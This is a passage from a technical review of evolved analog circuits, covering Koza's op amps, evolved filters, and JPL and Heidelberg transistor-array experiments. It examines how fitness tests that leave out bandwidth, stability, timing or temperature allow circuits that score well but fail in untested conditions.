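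The fitness function combined the same four kinds of penalty, and the checks at other frequencies came afterwards. Koza and colleagues report in the 1999 chapter that they simulated every finished circuit again in MicroSim, a commercial simulator. This was a useful precaution because the run had used their own heavily modified copy of SPICE, and an evolved circuit might have exploited an error in it.

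The results support the claim, at least for gain. The bandwidth of 79,333 Hz extends well beyond the audible range, and the 0.17% distortion at 1 kHz is about a fortieth of the 96 dB amplifier's. The transient run is also some evidence that the circuit did not oscillate under those conditions, since a growing oscillation would probably have distorted the output.

But the wide bandwidth was incidental, because capacitors don't affect a DC sweep. The July 1996 abstract lists capacitors among the circuit's components, and the group's capacitor-creating function gives values in microfarads. A 1-microfarad capacitor across a 1-kilohm load would have cut the bandwidth to about 159 Hz without changing the score.

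The published gain is also slightly lower in the unscored test at 1,000 Hz (59.7 dB, or a factor of about 966) than in the scored DC sweep (60 dB, or a factor of 1,000). If the 60 dB run counted its gain penalty in the same way as the 96 dB run, a test at 1,000 Hz would have added about 34 points to the final score of 0.178, or nearly 200 times that score. The circuit matched its target gain to within about 0.02% in the DC sweep and missed it by about 3% at 1,000 Hz, though a loss of 0.3 dB is harmless in most uses.

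Bias and distortion came out much better here because the search reached its target gain, so the gain penalty almost disappeared and the other terms could influence selection. With the same weight of 0.1, the bias of 0.2 volts would account for 0.02 of the 0.178-point score, or about 11%. In the 96 dB run, its share was less than a millionth. Almost identical fitness functions can therefore produce very different selection pressures, depending on whether the target gain is within reach.

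### How much worse is the 96 dB amplifier?

The 96 dB amplifier has 37 times the bias of the other amplifier, about 40 times the distortion and roughly a seventieth of the bandwidth. But it also has 65 times the gain, and op amps are normally used with feedback, which reduces gain and improves the other three.

The 60 dB amplifier has a gain-bandwidth product of 79 MHz, close to the 70 MHz of the other two circuits. This makes the trade between gain and bandwidth more plausible, since the figure comes from a separate run with a different target. It also means that the smaller amplifier's wide bandwidth comes more from its modest gain than from a better design.

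Suppose a designer added enough feedback to the 96 dB amplifier to bring its gain down to 1,000. If it has one dominant pole and remains stable, its bandwidth rises 65-fold and its bias falls by the same factor. The distortion falls less, because there is less gain available to correct errors at 2 and 3 kHz, where the main harmonics of a 1 kHz tone would be. The estimate below also assumes the same output amplitude:

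| | 96 dB amplifier with feedback (calculated) | 60 dB amplifier (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 60 dB | 60 dB |
| Bias | 0.11 V | 0.2 V |
| Distortion at 1 kHz | roughly 0.2 to 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Bandwidth | 70 kHz | 79 kHz |

On these numbers the two are about equally good. Many general-purpose commercial op amps have a full-gain bandwidth of only tens of hertz or less, so the 96 dB circuit's 1,078 Hz isn't a defect.

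The riskiest assumption is that the amplifier is stable. If the circuit has two equal poles besides the dominant one, they need to lie above about 32 kHz for the amplifier to be stable at a gain of 1,000, and above about 35 MHz with full feedback, where the overall gain is 1. The published bandwidth gives only the position of the dominant pole, and the figures for the two generations don't include phase margin.

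Using feedback to fix the three visible faults therefore depends on a fourth property, which the fitness function did not select for. The 96 dB amplifier may well have worked with feedback, particularly at high gains, where the requirement is less strict, but the score and the later measurements are not enough to determine this.

### What Koza's group claimed

Most of what is known about these weaknesses comes from Koza's group, which ran the AC and transient analyses left out of the fitness function and published the unflattering results. The group also included the generation 50 figures, which are the only evidence of a trade-off within the run.

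The 1996 abstracts describe the 60 dB amplifier as low-distortion and low-bias, with good frequency generalization. The abstracts for the 96 dB amplifier keep only "low-distortion". Even that is generous for 7.07% distortion, since hi-fi amplifiers usually stay well below 1%. The label might be fair with enough feedback, but the published figure is for the amplifier at full gain.

Koza and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a computer could design such a circuit at all. Their abstract for *96 Decibel Operational Amplifier* begins with the lack of any general technique for designing analog circuits automatically, and they claim only that a design for a 96 dB op amp "can be evolved". A working topology with high gain was enough to show this.

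*Design of a 96 Decibel operational amplifier and other problems* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1996) makes a more ambitious claim in its full title, which calls the evolved solutions "competitive with human performance". The abstract makes that comparison directly for three other problems, in cellular automata and molecular biology, but for the op amp it again says only that a design can be evolved. It also says that the user has to supply only a parts bin and a fitness measure for "the major operating characteristics of an op amp".

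By that standard, the DC sweep was too narrow, since bandwidth and stability are major characteristics of any op amp. A human designer offering a 96 dB amplifier would also be expected to state its phase margin and noise. Koza's group later moved to a 16-element fitness measure, which better matches the promise in the abstract.

The evidence from both amplifiers is also limited by the small number of runs. In the 1999 chapter, Koza and colleagues write that each of their six problems, including the 60 dB amplifier, gave a satisfactory result on the first or second trial. That leaves too few circuits to estimate how often a DC-scored amplifier would have poor bandwidth. The 79,333 Hz bandwidth could be typical of such runs or unusually high.

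## Which evolved circuits were scored on frequency response alone, and how did they fare?

Evolved circuits scored on frequency response alone are usually passive filters, which consist of resistors, capacitors and inductors, with no transistors or power supply. Researchers have measured faults, mostly mild, in a few of these filters. Amplifiers scored only on AC response can fail in far more ways, but there is very little published evidence that they did.

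### Why an AC sweep nearly suffices for passive filters

The lowpass filter that Koza's group evolved has become a standard benchmark. Its 101 test frequencies are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 61 in the pass band and 35 in the stop band. The 30-millivolt tolerance allows a loss of about 0.26 dB below 1,000 Hz, and the 1-millivolt tolerance requires a reduction of 60 dB above 2,000 Hz.

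A passive filter can't start oscillating by itself, because it has no source of energy. With the input switched off, the energy E stored in its capacitors and inductors changes at the rate

dE/dt = −Σ R·i²

where the sum runs over all the resistors and i is the current through each one. The right-hand side is never positive, so the stored energy can't grow and the circuit has no pole with a positive real part. The growing natural response that can make an amplifier's AC result meaningless therefore doesn't exist here. Ideal resistors, capacitors and inductors are also linear, which rules out distortion and slew-rate limits. For such a circuit, gain and phase at all frequencies determine the output for any input.

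Most filter scores use only the gain, though, and a good gain curve doesn't guarantee good behaviour in time. Lohn, Colombano and colleagues, in *Towards Evolving Electronic Circuits for Autonomous Space Applications*, set one of their filter tasks so that a third-order Butterworth filter would solve it. This is a common textbook design with a gain curve that falls smoothly and has no peak. If its input suddenly steps from 0 to 1 volt, the output of an ideal version is

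v(t) = 1 − e^(−x) − (2/√3) · e^(−x/2) · sin(√3·x/2), with x = 2πf·t

where f is the cutoff frequency. The output overshoots its final value by about 8%, and with a cutoff at 925 Hz the peak comes 0.85 milliseconds after the step. This hardly matters in an audio filter, but it could matter in one that cleans up a control signal, and a gain score doesn't penalize it.

The tests also left out the difference between ideal and real parts. The hardest filter task in the same paper allowed a loss of only 0.01 dB in the pass band. In a test fixture with 1-kilohm source and load resistors, 2.3 ohms of extra resistance in series with the signal would use up that allowance. The wire in a large inductor easily has more resistance than that. The only stray resistors in the evolved circuit were about a micro-ohm each, and Lohn and colleagues added them only to help the simulator converge.

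### What happened when somebody built the filters

Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, evolved lowpass filters for nearly the same specification and built four of them. They wrote that no simulation-based study in the literature had built and tested its evolved circuits.

Their score was the inverse of a weighted error sum over 101 frequencies, so higher was better. They scored the ordinary filters only on the intact circuit, but they also evolved some filters for damage tolerance. They simulated a partial short circuit by putting a resistor in parallel with one component, and a partial disconnection by putting the resistor in series instead. The fitness function took the worst result over all the components at one or two levels of damage.

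The ordinary filters worked well until a component developed a fault. When a 500-ohm resistor partly shorted the most critical component, the best ordinary filter stopped working as a filter, while the best tolerant one kept the shape of its curve and lost only 6.27% of the area under it. Over five runs, the summed worst-case score under partial shorts averaged 1.63 for ordinary evolution and 3.11 for the best of the tolerant versions. For partial disconnections, the averages were 1.14 and 1.23, a difference too small to mean much because the tolerant runs varied by 0.37.

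The filters that tolerated shorts reached a score of about 0.18 at best, compared with about 0.30 for the ordinary filters. These scores correspond to weighted errors of roughly 5.6 and 3.3 volts. So at least near the end of the search, an AC score on the intact circuit favours circuits that tolerate less damage.

For the hardware tests, Kim and colleagues chose two damage-tolerant filters and two "tamper-evident" ones, which they had evolved to fail as soon as anyone modified a component. They rounded each evolved component value to the nearest one in the E-12 series, a commercial range with twelve values per factor of ten, so a value could shift by up to 11%. They fed in a 2-volt sine wave and measured the output with an oscilloscope at 12 frequencies between 41 Hz and 100 kHz.

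The damage-tolerant filters gave curves similar to those from SPICE. The tamper-evident filters behaved differently as soon as standard component values were used, as one would expect of circuits selected for fragility. Even the component to which each was least sensitive changed. Two filters can therefore both pass an AC test at their exact component values but differ greatly in how well they tolerate the change to standard ones.

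At low frequencies, all four filters put out only 910 to 960 millivolts, compared with 1 volt in the simulation. Kim and colleagues don't give a cause, but resistance in the inductors is plausible. About 80 to 200 ohms in series with the signal would produce the whole loss, and one of the circuits needed inductors of 180 and 220 millihenries, which the group assembled from several smaller coils. The signal generator's output resistance may also have contributed.

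A shortfall of 40 to 90 millivolts is a serious failure by the standards of the fitness functions, since it exceeds the 30-millivolt tolerance that Koza's group used. If it held at all 61 pass-band frequencies, it would add between 24 and 55 to a score that evolution had brought down to 0.00781. For most users it would be trivial, because a flat loss of 0.4 to 0.8 dB doesn't change the shape of the filter's response and a little amplification restores the level.

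The group did not build the ordinary AC-scored filter, which would have been the most informative one here. The four they built came from searches designed to lower or raise sensitivity. Physical tests have not become a standard step since then. *A novel tree-based representation for evolving analog circuits* (Shi, Minku and Yao, 2022) still relied on circuit simulation to verify that its evolved circuits were feasible.

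### Amplifiers and active filters

A circuit with transistors and a power supply can oscillate, latch, distort and overheat, so AC-only scoring is much riskier. But the best-known evolved amplifiers are not examples of it. Koza's group scored its 96 dB amplifier on a DC sweep. Lohn and colleagues used frequency response for their filters but switched to DC gain, bias and linearity for their two amplifiers. They ran the AC analysis afterwards, along with a transient simulation of a 1 kHz sine wave:

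| | 75 dB amplifier | 85 dB amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| DC gain (scored) | 74.53 dB | 85.41 dB |
| Bias at the output (scored) | 3.64 V | 5.44 V |
| AC gain (checked afterwards) | 74.36 dB | 85.46 dB |
| 3 dB bandwidth (checked afterwards) | 7.59 kHz | 282.8 kHz |
| Power consumption | 0.82 W | 8.17 W |

The paper lists power among the objectives for its amplifiers but leaves it out of the formula for these runs, so power may not have counted toward the score.

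The second amplifier has more gain than the first and also 37 times the bandwidth. The product of gain and bandwidth is about 40 MHz for the first circuit and 5.3 GHz for the second, compared with 70 to 79 MHz for all three circuits from Koza's group. Scoring circuits at DC evidently doesn't force bandwidth down at a fixed rate as gain rises. The second amplifier may be faster because it uses ten times the power, since larger currents charge the transistors' capacitances more quickly, but two circuits are too few to confirm this.

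Eight watts is a lot for a small-signal amplifier, and the simulation did not include the resulting heat. On a heatsink that warms by 10 °C per watt, this amplifier would run about 80 °C hotter than its surroundings, and its operating point could shift considerably.

The transient check used a sine wave with an amplitude of only 1 microvolt, which the two amplifiers turn into about 5 and 19 millivolts. The output waveforms look clean, which is some evidence against a fast-growing oscillation but very little evidence about distortion at an output of several volts.

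The closest match to an AC-scored amplifier comes from Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco (1999), who evolved an amplifier for an AM radio receiver. The desired frequency response was the only objective in their first set of experiments, and they added three more in the second. Frequency response alone may well not be enough for a radio, because distortion of two strong stations can create extra tones at the frequency of a third. But the paper's abstract doesn't report this fault in the first set of circuits, or give any failure as the reason for the extra objectives.

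Durev and Gadjeva, in *An Approach to Analog Circuit Synthesis using Genetic Algorithms*, demonstrated their method on a high-pass and a band-pass active filter, a type of circuit that combines op amps with resistors and capacitors. They used the matrix equations of linear circuit analysis, and how well such a calculation matches the built filter also depends on the op-amp model. Barchanek (2014), who optimized active filters with real op-amp parameters, explains that an op amp's gain falls with frequency, which adds a pole to the filter and makes an ideal design ineffective.

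Suppose a stage needs a gain of 100 up to 50 kHz, and the op amp has a gain-bandwidth product of 1 MHz. With an ideal op amp in the simulation, the gain at 50 kHz is 100. With the real op amp, the bandwidth is 10 kHz and the gain at 50 kHz is about 20. AC analysis would show this drop if the netlist contained a realistic op amp. Adding a transient or noise analysis to the fitness function wouldn't correct the model, so it makes sense to check the component models before adding more analyses.

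### The documented failures

The published failures under AC-only scoring, or close to it, make a short list:

| Circuit | What the score used | Failed behaviour | How it was found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowpass filter | AC gain of the intact circuit | Stopped filtering when one component was partly shorted | Simulation | Kim and colleagues |
| Two damage-tolerant and two tamper-evident lowpass filters | AC gain, intact and with simulated damage | Low-frequency output of 910–960 mV, not 1 V | Oscilloscope, on built circuits | Kim and colleagues |
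| Two tamper-evident lowpass filters | AC gain, intact and with simulated damage | Response changed with standard component values | Tests with standard parts | Kim and colleagues |
| AM-receiver amplifier, first experiments | Frequency response | None reported in the abstract | – | Zebulum and colleagues |

All the confirmed entries are passive filters from one group. There appears to be no published measurement of an evolved amplifier or active filter that scored well on an AC sweep alone and then oscillated, distorted, drifted or was too noisy. Such a circuit is easy to construct on paper, and an AC-only search could well produce one, but the evidence doesn't show that this has happened repeatedly.

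The gap in the record isn't strong evidence that these circuits were fine, either. Few researchers built their circuits, and those who abandoned a bad one had little reason to publish it. Surveys don't help much. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova compiled a table of 28 earlier efforts, including ten lowpass filters and thirteen amplifiers. It has columns for the type of algorithm, the number of components and whether the circuit was evolved in simulation or in hardware, but none for the analysis used to score the circuit or for any later test.

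### Test signals for an unknown nonlinear circuit

If an AC sweep is not enough for a nonlinear circuit, a transient simulation can replace it, but the researcher then has to choose the input signal. This choice is hardest when the target is a "black box", an existing circuit that the researcher can measure only at its terminals, because evolution then has to find a circuit that gives the same output for every input.

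The frequency response of a linear black box can be used to predict its response to any practical signal, because the signal is a sum of sine waves and the response to a sum is the sum of the separate responses. A circuit with ten capacitors and inductors has a transfer function with at most 21 unknown coefficients, so exact gain and phase at just 11 frequencies are in principle enough to determine its response to everything else.

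Nonlinear circuits don't offer this shortcut. Doubling the input may not double the output, and the response to two tones isn't the sum of the responses to each. Suppose the black box passes signals unchanged but clips them at ±0.6 volts. If every test signal has an amplitude of 0.5 volts, a plain wire gets a perfect score, even though its output is wrong by 1.4 volts when the input is 2 volts. A test at higher amplitude would reveal that error, but it might not reveal the error if the black box were a circuit that starts clipping only after a long, high-amplitude signal has charged a capacitor. Even a crude signal of ten steps, each at one of twenty voltages, has about 10 trillion variants, so no fitness function can try them all.

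Work on this problem has compared several ways of choosing the tests. An incremental algorithm outperformed naive approaches, and evolution produced nonlinear circuits whose output over time closely matched that of the black boxes. Such an algorithm generally starts with a few tests and extends them as the candidates improve. This probably helps because random early circuits fail a large, difficult test set so badly that their scores barely distinguish the promising ones. The reported match is supposed to hold for any time-varying input, but a finite set of trials can support that claim only for inputs similar to the ones tried.

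Making a task harder in stages doesn't always help, however. Lohn and colleagues tried it on amplifiers with four objectives, for gain, bias, power and linearity. In 25 runs with fixed, demanding targets, the best circuits met 2.12 objectives on average. When the targets began easy and tightened every 50 generations, the average was 1.48. The DC test stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't contradict the black-box work, but it suggests that the benefit depends on what changes from stage to stage.

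Sapargaliyev and Kalganova write that transient analysis produces more robust circuits than DC analysis but takes more computing time. The gain in robustness seems likely for nonlinear circuits, but they say this while reviewing earlier work and give no failure rates. Transient analysis can also miss failures, because even a simple nonlinear circuit can run normally for a long time and then switch to a different behaviour with no outside cause. A search that simulates a few milliseconds per candidate has almost no chance of catching this.

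## Does testing candidates on a real chip reveal what was not measured?

Testing on a real chip partly reveals what was not measured. A real chip has the stray capacitance, leakage and nonlinearity that a simulator may leave out, so an error in the model can't give a candidate a good score. But the score still depends on what the test equipment applies and records, which is usually a few inputs over a few milliseconds at one temperature. Circuits that passed such tests include logic gates that work only when the inputs arrive in one order, and a tone detector whose tuning shifts with temperature.

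### Faster tests on real transistors

Most of this work uses a field programmable transistor array (FPTA), a chip of transistors joined by electronic switches. Each candidate is a string of bits that sets the switches. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues describe an early array from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*. The array had eight transistors and 24 switches, which allow about 17 million settings.

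The group searched for a circuit whose output current is a bell-shaped function of the input voltage. The search took about 20 minutes when simulated on a supercomputer, and the group estimated that it would take about 5 seconds on the chip. Only a fraction of the circuits evolved in simulation worked on the chip. Circuits evolved on the chip stayed stable on other copies of the chip, and the group concluded that only evolution directly in hardware appears to guarantee a valid solution.

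"Valid" here means that real transistors produced the target response. This is an advantage over simulation, but only for the response the group tested.

### Logic gates that work at one speed

Digital circuits are built from logic gates, but at the level of single transistors these gates are analog circuits too. An OR gate's output is high if at least one input is high, and an AND gate's output is high only if both are. NOR and NAND gates give the opposite outputs.

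*Evolving circuits in seconds* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2002) describes evolving circuits on a stand-alone board that held an FPTA and a processor for the evolutionary algorithm. The board evaluated about 100,000 circuits in tens to hundreds of seconds, or roughly a millisecond each. The paper warns that a solution can be unsatisfactory overall when the fitness function does not fully express what the user wants, and gives the time scale on which logic circuits respond as an example. It proposes changing the fitness function and testing more.

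*Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, a later JPL paper by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, shows the fault in an evolved NAND gate. The gate gives the right outputs when its inputs change every few microseconds but the wrong ones when they change over seconds. The group evolved several such circuits, which work only if the inputs switch before stored charge leaks away.

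Suppose the output depends on charge held by a stray capacitance of 1 picofarad, with a leakage resistance of 100 gigohms. The charge decays with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The gate loses 0.01% of it in 10 microseconds, far too little to affect the output, but practically all of it in a second. A human designer takes for granted that a logic gate should also work with slow inputs, so the requirement is easy to leave out of a fitness function. The opposite mistake also happens, when candidates are scored only with slow inputs and the resulting gates are slow.

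The order of the test inputs also matters. The same paper describes an OR gate that was tested on each of the four input combinations once, in a single order. The output had to rise at the first change and then stay high, so it never had to fall during the test. When the group later tried the other input changes, the output took far too long to fall.

A two-input gate has 12 possible changes from one input combination to another. In an OR, NOR or NAND gate, six of them change the output. The group adopted a sequence of seven input settings that covers all six. The other six changes should leave the output unchanged, but the sequence doesn't check them.

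An evolved AND gate worked with a fixed capacitor as its load, but its output voltage degraded when it had to drive a copy of itself. Evolution had connected the inputs to transistor terminals that draw current, so each gate loaded the one before it. The group could prevent this by using a copy of the candidate as the load in every test, or by allowing inputs to connect only to the transistors' gate terminals, which draw almost no current. With the second method, gates that could drive each other evolved almost ten times faster.

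Žaloudek and Sekanina later listed poor transient response, weak driving capability and wrong operation at other time scales as typical problems of evolved gates. The NAND and OR faults appeared in transient simulations, but a physical test with the same inputs would have missed them too.

Physical testing can make the time-scale problem harder to fix. A chip runs in real time, so testing a one-second response takes one second. At that rate, the 100,000 evaluations on JPL's board would take about 28 hours. A simulator, by contrast, can take long steps while nothing in the circuit changes.

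### An evolved gate in silicon

Stoica and colleagues applied these lessons to a gate that works as NAND or NOR depending on whether its supply is 1.8 or 3.3 volts. They knew of no conventional design that did this. They evolved it in SPICE, typically with 40 candidates per generation for 400 generations. They tested each candidate on every input change that should alter the output, and each simulation covered 1.5 seconds, long enough to expose gates that relied on stored charge. Inputs could connect only to transistor gate terminals.

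The group then had the winning design made as a permanent chip instead of configuring it on an FPTA. The chip's measured waveforms agreed very well with the simulation for all the input sequences. Evolution had scored the design at 1 kHz with a load of 40 picofarads, but it also worked at 1 MHz with a load of 1 picofarad, equal to about four similar gates.

The paper presents this as the first fabricated circuit with an evolved topology. Kim and colleagues seem to have overlooked it when they wrote in 2009 that no simulation-based study had built and tested its evolved circuits.

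The group left supply voltage and temperature out of the score and checked them afterwards. The finished design worked with the supply 10% too high or too low, and at −20 and 200 °C. The paper doesn't describe heating the fabricated chip, so these checks were probably simulations. Most, but not all, of the group's other evolved gates also passed them.

That result is better than one would expect from the same paper's general warning that evolved designs do not normally work outside the conditions in which they evolved. Logic gates may be a favourable case because their outputs only need to be clearly high or clearly low. A moderate shift in the operating point does them no harm, but it could ruin an amplifier.

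This chip shows that a simulation with well-chosen tests can predict how an evolved circuit behaves in silicon. The result comes from one chip with one kind of gate, so it doesn't establish how often evolved designs work once fabricated. In this case, the choice of inputs and loads may have mattered more than whether the test was physical.

### Charge left by the previous candidate

Reusing one chip for thousands of tests creates an error that doesn't occur in SPICE simulations. Each SPICE run starts from its own DC solution, but a physical candidate starts with whatever charge the previous one left. Stoica and colleagues reported in 2002 that such transient and memory effects made some of their evolved solutions unstable.

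The problem is worst for a transistor whose gate has nothing connected to fix its voltage. Charge left by the previous candidate can hold that transistor on or off for the whole test. The score then depends on both candidates, and the circuit may behave differently when a user loads it alone or after a different one.

In *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, Trefzer (2006) found the same effect on an FPTA at Heidelberg University, but thought selection would mostly remove such circuits because they are unstable. That seems reasonable if the algorithm measures good candidates again in later generations, after different predecessors. If it keeps the first score, a lucky candidate can survive a long time. Measuring each finalist after several different predecessors would be a quick check.

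### Why a true DC test would take forever

SPICE solves directly for the settled output, but on a chip the output must settle before it can be measured. Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel point out in *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits* that a literal DC test would need an infinite wait before each reading.

If a voltage approaches its final value with a time constant τ, the fraction of the change still to come after a wait of t is

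e^(−t/τ)

However long a test lasts, it can miss a slower process. The Heidelberg system took 512 readings per candidate, each in less than 15 microseconds, so a test lasted about 8 milliseconds. A 5-volt drift with a time constant of one second would move the output by only about 0.04 volts in that time. Calibration errors could be around 0.1 volts, so the drift could easily go unnoticed.

Since they couldn't wait forever, Langeheine and colleagues tried to stop candidates from exploiting the timing of the test. They evolved five types of logic gate on a five-by-five corner of an FPTA with 256 transistor cells. For each type they did 90 runs, in three groups of 30:

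- In the first group, one input stayed at each of eight voltages while the other swept upwards through 64 values.
- In the second group, the 64 values came in random order.
- In the third group, the values were random and the two inputs also swapped roles at random.

Afterwards, the researchers measured the best circuit from each run with forward sweeps, backward sweeps and random values, in both input orders and on two chips.

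The NOR gates from the first group had a low average error only on the forward sweep used to score them during evolution. Their average error in the other tests was so high that Langeheine and colleagues considered most of them useless there. The circuits must have been using the order of the test voltages as well as the voltages themselves.

The paper doesn't identify the mechanism, but one possibility is that the circuit latches as the moving input rises and resets only when that input drops suddenly. During a forward sweep, the moving input rises gradually and then drops from 5 volts to 0 in one jump, so such a circuit would give the right output at every point. It would then fail when the input came down gradually.

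Random order largely fixed the problem. For the third group, the average error was almost the same in all the later tests. The second group did better when the inputs kept the roles they had during evolution, which suggests that even the choice of which input to vary affected the circuits. Langeheine and colleagues concluded that the fitness test needs to include every input scenario the circuit has to handle.

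However, poor tests sometimes still produced good circuits. The best NAND gate of all 90 runs, judged by its worst result across all the tests, came from run 9, in the forward-sweep group. A forward sweep is a poor test because it gives unsound circuits the same score as sound ones.

Applying the inputs in random order stops a circuit from relying on a predictable sequence, but it doesn't change the length of the test, so a circuit that needs its inputs to change every few microseconds can still pass. That is why Langeheine and colleagues call their results "quasi DC". They also note that the scoring and the later tests left out power consumption and covered dynamic behaviour only by requiring circuits to settle in time.

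### Taking the Heidelberg circuits off the chip

Trefzer continued this work on the same type of FPTA before moving on to op amps with several objectives. He evolved six types of logic gate and a comparator, a circuit whose output indicates which of two voltages is higher. He again randomized the order of the test voltages and swapped the inputs. He read the gates' outputs about 1.1 microseconds after each input change, and the comparators' outputs after about 1.3 microseconds.

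He did 50 runs for each type of circuit with an algorithm that left no loose connections, so that he could convert the results into SPICE netlists. He then compared the best circuit of each run on the chip, in simulation and on two further chips:

| | DC simulation | Transient simulation | Two other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | Many worse than on the chip | Clearly worse than in DC simulation | Equally good |
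| Comparators | About half failed | About three quarters failed | Slightly worse, by 0.15–0.25 V of error |

Across the simulations, about 50 to 70% of the logic gates failed. But for every type of circuit, at least one of the 50 worked as well in DC simulation as on the chip.

A failure in simulation doesn't prove that the circuit is bad. The netlists included the average resistance of the FPTA's switches but not their stray capacitance, so Trefzer expected worse transient results. The failures show that the circuit, or its simulated version, depends on something that the netlist describes wrongly or leaves out.

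Trefzer thought the main cause was that evolution often joined two signals directly, whereas a designer would have used each to control a separate transistor. One such circuit behaved roughly like a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included the switch resistances. With transistors alone, it was an inverter, because the useful behaviour came from the switch resistances, which a permanent version of the circuit would not have.

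The schematics also revealed a fault that had not appeared on the chip or in simulation. In the best AND gate, two transistors pulled the input voltages upwards. This did no harm in the tests because strong amplifiers held the inputs at the right voltages. An ordinary gate driving those inputs might not be able to hold them there, and Trefzer warned that such circuits could cause problems in real use. JPL's AND gate had a similar weakness, which appeared only when it had to drive a copy of itself.

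In *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform*, Mrazek and Vasicek interpret Trefzer's simulation results as evidence that evolved circuits depend heavily on the platform. This is fair if "platform" means the design of the FPTA rather than the individual chip, since the gates worked equally well on all three chips. Trefzer concluded that evolution had not exploited manufacturing differences between them.

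The comparators were a small exception, with slightly worse results, plausibly because their tests concentrated on the exact voltage at which the output should switch, and the actual switching point varies a little between chips. The gates were not scored on inputs between 2 and 3 volts, so a small shift in their switching point did not lower their scores.

JPL had already tried combining the two kinds of test in what the group called mixtrinsic evolution, which sends each candidate at random to either the simulator or the chip. Over many generations, designs that do badly in either one tend to die out. This would select against circuits that need the FPTA's switch resistances, if the simulation leaves those resistances out. Circuits that fail with slow inputs or weak drivers could still survive if both tests used the same fast signals and strong amplifiers.

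### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known circuit from physical evolution depends on its individual chip. Thompson (1997) evolved it on a field programmable gate array, a commercial chip of reconfigurable logic cells. The circuit could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with one input and one output. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output steadily high for one and steadily low for the other. Each test used half-second bursts of the tones.

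The final circuit told the two tones apart almost perfectly. It had no clock, although its cells respond in nanoseconds and the tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. But it performed worse on another chip of the same model. A few cells also affected its reliability even though they weren't connected to the rest of the circuit. They lie next to the paths of important signals and probably alter the delays of those signals.

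When the temperature changes, the circuit still distinguishes high tones from low ones, but the frequency range over which its output changes from low to high moves up or down. Between 1 and 10 kHz the output alternates between low and high, and it spends more time high as the frequency rises. The fitness function used only 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, so that range could move some distance without affecting the score. The shift would matter to anyone who wanted the circuit to separate, say, 3 kHz from 4 kHz.

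The circuit also worked well in some ways that evolution did not require. It responds correctly to the length of a single pulse. The tests were short, but a sudden change of behaviour after hours of normal running is very unlikely, because analysis of the wiring showed that the circuit returns to a fixed state during every high half of the input wave.

The core of the timing mechanism remains unexplained. During a pulse the circuit settles and shows no measurable activity, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end its output depends on the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a version built from separate chips reproduced this. One guess is that some stray capacitance charges slowly. If so, the circuit relies on the kind of stored charge that made JPL's gates fail with slow inputs.

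Trefzer's gates moved between chips without trouble and Thompson's discriminator didn't, perhaps because their tasks differ. A logic gate needs output voltages on the right side of a wide gap, while the discriminator has to measure time with components that weren't designed for it. Any physical effect lasting a fraction of a millisecond is useful for that, including effects that vary from chip to chip.

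According to Stoica and colleagues, Thompson later scored candidates on several chips and at different temperatures during evolution, to make them robust to differences in both. Horrocks and Khalifa had earlier done something similar in simulation, by averaging a candidate's scores over many variations in manufacturing.

Averaging a circuit's scores across conditions rewards robustness but doesn't guarantee it. With five conditions, a circuit that works perfectly in four and fails completely in the fifth averages 80%, the same as a circuit that scores 80% in all five. Scoring each circuit by its worst result, as Kim and colleagues did for damaged filters, would distinguish the two.

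### Circuits evolved at up to 280 °C

In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at JPL evolved a circuit at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until the circuit stopped working properly, and then ran evolution again on the hot chip. They wanted spacecraft electronics that could repair themselves, rather than one circuit that works over a wide temperature range.

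The first circuit was a half-wave rectifier, which passes one half of each wave and holds its output constant during the other. The test signal was a 2 kHz sine wave of 2 volts. The score was the sum of the errors between the actual and target waveforms, so lower was better. The starting circuits averaged about 100,000, and the best circuit at room temperature reached about 4,500. Its output degraded badly at 280 °C. The replacement that evolved at that temperature scored about 6,000, a third worse than the first circuit at room temperature but still close to the target waveform.

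The second was an amplifier with a gain of 2. One cell of the FPTA formed a conventional op amp, and evolution designed the feedback around it using three more cells. The group scored the amplifier on a single 1 kHz sine wave of 50 millivolts and recovered its function at 245 °C. They did the same for low-pass filters at 230 °C. The paper puts the theoretical limit for low-voltage silicon devices at about 250 °C. Sekanina (2005) reports in his thesis that evolution can also form computing elements at extremely low temperatures.

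Each JPL experiment scored circuits at one temperature at a time. The first rectifier was not scored at 280 °C, and it failed there. The second was not scored at 27 °C, so a probe that cooled down again might need a third circuit, or would have to reload the first from memory. Keymeulen and colleagues suggest storing suitable circuits before launch as one option. They kept the processor that ran the evolutionary algorithm at room temperature, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

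Self-repair also depends on detecting the damage. The system would switch circuits when its own measurements show that the current one is starting to deteriorate. Checking the amplifier with the same 1 kHz tone would detect a loss of gain at that frequency but could miss added noise or distortion.

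## What changes when several analyses are scored together?

Each extra test lets selection act on another property. But the evolutionary algorithm has to rank the candidates, and the test results are in decibels, volts, amps and degrees, which have no natural common scale. Combining them carelessly can give a useless circuit the score of a good amplifier.

### The wire trap

*Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, by Koza, Jones and colleagues, gives an example in which gain, bias and distortion count equally. A plain wire from input to output adds no bias or distortion, so it immediately scores well. Almost any single change to the wire makes the score worse, so the search can get stuck among circuits that don't amplify.

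Some invented numbers show the trap. Let each penalty run from 0 to 1, with a target gain of 40 dB:

| Circuit | Gain penalty | Bias penalty | Distortion penalty | Sum | Sum with 1 added below 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wire | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Crude 20 dB amplifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Good 40 dB amplifier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

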